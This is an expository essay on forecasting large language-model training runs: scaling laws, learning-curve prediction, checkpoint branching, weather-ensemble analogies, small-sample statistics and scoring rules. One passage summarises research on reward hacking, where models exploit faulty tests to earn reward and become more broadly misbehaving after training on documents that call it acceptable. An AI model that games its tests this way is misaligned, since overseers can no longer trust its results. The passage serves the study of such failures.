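A company about to train a very large model needs a forecast before there is anything to test, and will probably train that model only once. Repeating the run a few hundred times would give the odds directly, but would be too expensive. Forecasters can instead extrapolate from many small runs, extend the large run's learning curve once it has started, or train several copies from one of its checkpoints.

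### Extrapolating from small runs

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its data or the compute used in training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a common form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

C is compute, and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches as compute grows. A and α determine how quickly the loss approaches it. Forecasters fit L∞, A and α to small runs, then plug in the large run's compute to predict its loss.

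The further a forecast extrapolates, the more an error in α matters. Suppose α is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005. A thousandfold increase in compute should then cut the loss above the floor by 29%, with a standard error of about 3.5% of the remaining loss above the floor. A millionfold increase should cut it by half, with a standard error of about 7% of what remains.

This assumes that the forecaster knows the floor, which is hard to estimate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared independent fits, each from 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million weights. The fits agreed well near those sizes, but their floors varied widely, and a forecast for a large enough model depends almost entirely on the floor. Laws fitted to models with up to 34 million weights did give good forecasts over a shorter extrapolation, to models with 268 million.

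That accuracy took 256 random choices of learning rate and other settings at each model size. With 64, Lourie and colleagues got only a rough law, and with 4 or 16 they could not fit a usable one. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The search is still practical, because one run of a billion-weight model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million weights.

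A law fitted to the best-tuned runs predicts the loss of a well-tuned large model, but not the spread between seeds or the chance of a particular behaviour. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities. That may be true of average scores, but the Qwen copies whose training losses formed a single smooth peak still split into two groups by how they handled the format of a test.

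When only some runs acquire an ability, the forecaster has to extrapolate the share that do. Suppose 15 of 50 runs have the ability at 100 million weights and 25 of 50 at a billion. If the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in weights, the share at 10 billion should be 70%. But chance variation in those hundred runs gives a 95% interval from 40% to 89%, even if that assumption is correct.

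### Extending a learning curve

Once the large run is under way, its early results can inform the forecast. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a network, NeuNeu, that forecasts how a language model's test scores will develop. They trained it on 144 runs covering six model sizes and 24 datasets. To forecast a new run, NeuNeu used the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the language model gave to individual pieces of text.

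NeuNeu's forecasts of accuracy on 66 tests were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which converts loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. NeuNeu also picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the usual method.

It also gives a range that should contain 80% of the later scores, and 77.6% of them fell inside. This is good calibration, meaning the stated probabilities match how often things happen. But Hu and colleagues had only 18 new runs to test on. If a run turns out better than expected, many of its scores will fall above the range together, so thousands of scores from 18 runs are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent scores.

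Errors from the S-shaped curves were about four times as large on model families unlike those in the training data as on new seeds of familiar recipes. NeuNeu did better on the unfamiliar families, even though one of those models had 12 billion weights and the largest in its training data had one billion.

Forecasters who fit a curve often state their uncertainty by refitting it to random resamples of their data and reporting how much the predictions vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that this range is too narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about where the curve lies, while individual runs also scatter around the curve. The paper uses conformal prediction, which sets some runs aside, measures how far the forecasts miss them, and makes the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of the misses. A 90% interval requires at least nine set-aside runs.

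Conformal prediction assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the runs set aside, so each run, including the new one, is equally likely to have the largest prediction error. To make this more plausible, *Practical Scaling Laws* sets aside runs in the direction of the extrapolation. The planned run is still larger than any of them, so 90% coverage is not guaranteed.

### Branching from a checkpoint

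Branching means training several copies from one checkpoint, usually with the remaining data in a different order for each. A copy that starts 20% of the way through uses 80% of the compute of a full run. Ten copies that start at 90% together use as much compute as one full run, but by then training is less sensitive to small differences and there is less left to forecast.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives an example from a model with 1.6 billion weights. The researchers took a checkpoint at 90% of training and finished the run three times on separate data. The average scores were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, while the scores on one common-sense test were 64.8, 63.1 and 63.4.

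If scores follow a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval based on three runs extends about five standard deviations on either side of their average. A fourth copy's average score should then lie between about 55.1 and 56.1, and its common-sense score between 59 and 68. The researchers offer the small spread in average scores as a guide to the variance of their experiments, but it probably underestimates that variance because the three copies shared the first 90% of training.

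*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure what such a comparison leaves out. The researchers compare a run with a branch from one of its checkpoints and with an independent run that has different initial weights and data order. The branch keeps the optimizer's internal state and has no new warm-up, so restarting adds no disturbance. They also shuffle the remaining data in blocks, so that the run and its branch have trained on the same text whenever they are compared. If the branch ends up almost as far from the original as the independent run does, most of the variation the recipe can produce was still undetermined at the checkpoint.

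Forecasters can calculate odds from branches without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. If the original run's remaining data order is as random as the branches', the original is one more draw from the same distribution. With k branches, each of the k + 1 runs is then equally likely to score highest, and equally likely to score lowest, so the original has a 2/(k + 1) chance of ending outside the branches' range. That is 50% with three branches and 5% with 39.

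A branch takes as long to finish as the original run, so to get a forecast in advance, the developer has to pause the original or train the branches on faster hardware.

### How weather forecasters use ensembles

Meteorologists routinely forecast with many runs. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions, according to its *Introduction to chaos, predictability and ensemble forecasts*. If 15 runs produce heavy rain in a given place, the simplest estimate of its probability there is 15/51, or 29%.

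The spread of the runs also indicates how far to trust a forecast. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that the runs stay close together when the atmosphere is in a predictable state and separate quickly when it is not. Some aid agencies now choose a probability threshold in advance and send supplies before a storm if the forecast exceeds it.

Branching is the closest equivalent in training, but meteorologists can simulate the weather faster than it happens, and developers have no such shortcut.

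Meteorologists can also check their odds every day. If the true weather were exchangeable with the 51 runs, tomorrow's temperature in Paris, for example, would fall outside the range of the runs 2/52 of the time, or about 14 days a year. If it fell outside on 60 days, the forecasters would know that their runs were too similar to each other. A company that trains one very large model a year would need decades to collect the same evidence.

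### How little a few runs show

Suppose each run independently has a probability p of some failure. The chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs, none with the failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three good runs are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails more than half the time. With ten runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 26% if none fail and 39% if one does.

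A forecast needs a specific probability of failure, not just an upper bound. Someone who initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should give the next run a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing after n successful runs, which is 20% after three runs and 8% after ten. Someone with good reason to think that such failures are rare should give a lower figure, but their confidence then comes mostly from that reason and very little from the three runs.

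Testing the same models on more prompts doesn't help much. If a researcher trains k models and tests each on n prompts, the variance of the average result is roughly

(variance between runs)/k + (variance within a run)/(kn)

Suppose four models show a behaviour on 30% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs. With 1,000 prompts per model, the choice of prompts contributes about 0.7 points to the standard error of that average, and the choice of runs contributes 5 points. A researcher who treats the 4,000 answers as independent will report an error bar about a seventh of the right size. Adding more prompts would reduce only the 0.7-point contribution.

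This is why each run has to count as a single piece of evidence for a claim about a recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* treats repeated seeds as the control condition, because they show how much results vary when the recipe stays the same.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) gives a clear example of the difference this makes. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests to earn reward without doing the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave more widely. The researchers tried to prevent this wider misbehavior by first training a 70-billion-weight model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests.

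The documents seem to have increased misbehaviour. Four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of misbehaviour, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Each score summarised hundreds of test conversations. The error bars in the paper's main chart are based on pooled test results from all the runs in a group, which can understate the variation between runs, according to an appendix. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated the comparison with one score per run.

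They used a permutation test. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into a group of four and a group of five. If the documents had no effect, each division would be equally likely, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance, is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with groups of these sizes, however far apart the scores are. With three runs in each group there are only 20 divisions, and swapping the groups in the most extreme one gives an equally large difference, so the p-value can't go below 2/20, or 0.1.

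### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster says 30% and the outcome occurs, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because things with a 30% chance happen quite often. But a forecaster's record can still show how good their probabilities are, if the scoring method rewards honesty. One common method is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the outcome occurs and 0.09 if it does not. If the outcome's true probability is q, the expected score is

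(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. The absolute difference between p and o is not a proper score. If the true probability is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected difference of 0.42, while a forecast of 0% has an expected difference of 0.30, so forecasters scored this way would learn to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs.

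A proper scoring rule ranks forecasters reliably only over many outcomes. If the large run doesn't show the behaviour, a forecaster who said 0% scores better than one who said 30%, even if 30% was right. A single outcome is also weak evidence. If one forecaster says 30% and another says 50%, the absence of the behaviour is only 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. If 30% is right, it takes about 36 independent outcomes on average for the evidence to favour 30% over 50% by a factor of 20.

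Forecasting 36 properties of one model doesn't solve this, since the properties all depend on the same run. It is better to forecast one property for each of 36 smaller runs, but this only shows whether the forecaster is good at predicting small runs. The same method may not work for the large one.

### Slightly wrong models

Even hundreds of repeated runs may not give a reliable forecast if the method of forecasting from them is slightly wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that an almost correct model of a chaotic system can give badly wrong probabilities, even with the right distribution over starting points. They call the difference between the model's equations and the true ones structural model error.

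Their example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. An apprentice forecaster predicts how full the pond will be each week with the logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x). The true rule is almost the same:

x → 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³)

In a single step, the two rules never differ by more than 0.005. Frigg and colleagues gave both rules the same 1,024 starting points and counted how many ended in each of 32 equal intervals. The two distributions overlapped well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The researchers repeated the test with 2,048 different starting distributions. After eight weeks, the apprentice's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first example.

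This happens because the map roughly doubles errors at each step. Suppose the apprentice knows the starting value to within 0.0005. After eight doublings, that uncertainty grows to about 0.13, so the forecast still covers only part of the range. But an error of 0.005 in the first step doubles seven times to 0.64, which is enough to put the whole forecast in the wrong place.

Less obvious errors can also be costly. In a second experiment, the apprentice opens a casino that takes bets on four-week forecasts and pays out 1/p pounds per pound bet, where p is the model's probability. If the model gives 1% to something that really has a 10% chance, the casino pays £100 on a £1 bet one time in ten and loses £9 per bet on average. The gamblers knew no more than the casino, and each bet on every outcome whose stated probability fell in a certain range. Frigg and colleagues simulated 2,048 casinos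 with £1 million each. Most went bust after a few rounds, and the last failed after 40.

Frigg and colleagues suggest that forecasters with imperfect models should shorten their odds, for example by never quoting a figure below 20%. The casino then pays at most £5 per pound, which was enough to keep it in business in their simulation. The figures no longer add up to 100%, so they are not probabilities, and the paper leaves open how people should use them to make decisions. If small runs put the chance of a failure at one in 10,000, a developer might treat it as considerably more likely.

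### How general is the problem?

Eric Winsberg and several co-authors argue that the pond example proves less than Frigg and colleagues think. In *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), Goodwin and Winsberg treat the argument as an analogy between a simple map and the models scientists use, and claim that relevant differences between the two weaken it for much of climate science. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), by Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, accepts that model error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, as with Hurricane Sandy, but denies that this happens in general and says each case needs its own evidence.

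Frigg and Smith (2022) reply in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* that these criticisms fail. They maintain that model error limits probability forecasts in principle if the model is structurally unstable, meaning that a small change to its equations can change its behaviour a lot. The original paper puts the burden of proving stability on those who use the model, but concedes that nobody has rigorously proved that probabilities must drift apart in unstable systems. This concession supports Winsberg's request for case-by-case evidence, but it is no reason to trust a model just because it is nearly right.

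Weather forecasting is encouraging here because forecasters produce useful odds despite imperfect models. They partly allow for model error by altering the equations slightly in each of the 51 runs. Palmer says most weather models now also include random terms for processes too small to simulate, such as the formation of individual clouds. Forecasters can then use daily results to check whether these corrections are large enough.

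### Small runs as a model of a large one

Repeating a recipe at full size introduces no structural error, because the forecaster runs the same program they want to predict. Structural error arises when they use smaller or shorter runs instead.

The pond is only a partial guide to how serious this is. The apprentice's error grows because he applies a wrong rule repeatedly. A scaling law is a single curve fitted to finished runs, so it can be wrong without its errors doubling at every step. Branching is more like the pond. If the branches use slightly different software from the original run, they may give the wrong odds for what follows from the checkpoint they start from, though the odds for the recipe as a whole may be less affected. In the pond, the two distributions were similar again at weeks 16 and 32, when both had spread out, but Frigg and colleagues warn that this need not happen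 in other systems.

Lourie and colleagues' results include a good example of structural error in extrapolation. They compared language models that normalize their internal signals before each processing block with models that normalize them afterwards. When they let each design have its own loss floor, the fitted laws implied that normalizing afterwards would eventually give lower loss, at sizes beyond those they tested. When they assumed a shared floor, normalizing before remained better. Both fits predicted the losses of the largest models they had trained about equally well. Repeating the smallest runs with more seeds would do little to settle the question, because the losses of those runs are too far from the floor.

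*Foundations of the Scaling Law* notes that changing the data or the optimization can change the scaling curve. It recommends holding back some model sizes, predicting their results from the others, and looking for a trend in the errors. A forecaster might fit a law to models with up to 100 million weights, then predict the result at a billion weights before training that model. An accurate prediction is evidence for extrapolating by another factor of ten, but not much evidence for extrapolating by a factor of a thousand.

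Forecasting tools that learn from past runs, such as NeuNeu, could predict typical learning curves accurately and still underestimate how far two nearly identical runs can separate. Palmer describes an experiment by Selz and Craig that revealed a similar structural flaw in an AI weather model. They made the starting errors of weather forecasts a thousand times smaller. These tiny errors grew quickly in physics-based models, as theory predicts, but not in the AI model, which had learned to forecast typical weather well without learning how sensitive weather is. Hu and colleagues' calibration test is reassuring about accuracy, but nobody has run the equivalent test for rare behaviours.

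### Causes that all the runs share

The bounds for 3, 10 and 60 runs also assume that failures are independent. Runs of the same recipe share data, code and reward, so a flaw in any of these can affect every run.

A shared flaw is easy to find if it affects small models too, because the first run will reveal it. A flaw that affects only models above a certain size is harder to find. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the training data teaches a harmful skill that only very large models can learn. A thousand small runs without a failure would not reduce that 5%, although they would show that failures caused by the seed are very rare in small models. A single full-size run would reveal the flaw, but the company wants the forecast before that run.

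Small runs are more informative if they differ in more than the seed. A developer with enough compute for 60 small runs could train ten from each of six samples of the data, and use a different version of the training software for some of them. If failures cluster in one group, the cause is probably something those runs share. ECMWF similarly changes the equations as well as the starting conditions. This method can reveal only causes that the developer thinks to vary.

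### When developers step in

Engineers watch large runs and intervene when something goes wrong. Suppose 30% of a recipe's runs would diverge if left alone, but engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss jumps, and this nearly always works. Almost no finished run will have diverged, so a forecaster who said 30% will seem far too pessimistic, even though 30% was right for unattended runs. The forecast therefore has to specify whether it assumes that engineers will intervene.

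Interventions remove only the failures that people notice. If 5% of runs acquire a harmful behaviour that has no effect on the loss, independently of whether they diverge, 5% of finished models will still have it. A developer's long record of successful runs may then mostly reflect how well its engineers deal with visible problems.

The public record has a similar gap. If a tenth of runs fail and developers never publish the failed ones, a forecasting tool trained on published runs will have no failures in its training data. The two outliers among the fifty PolyPythias runs are especially useful because van der Wal and colleagues released them along with the ordinary runs.

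If a forecast of divergence leads engineers to lower the learning rate, they can still find out what would have happened by saving a checkpoint just before the change and training a second copy from that checkpoint without the change. In deterministic mode, that copy does exactly what the original run would have done.
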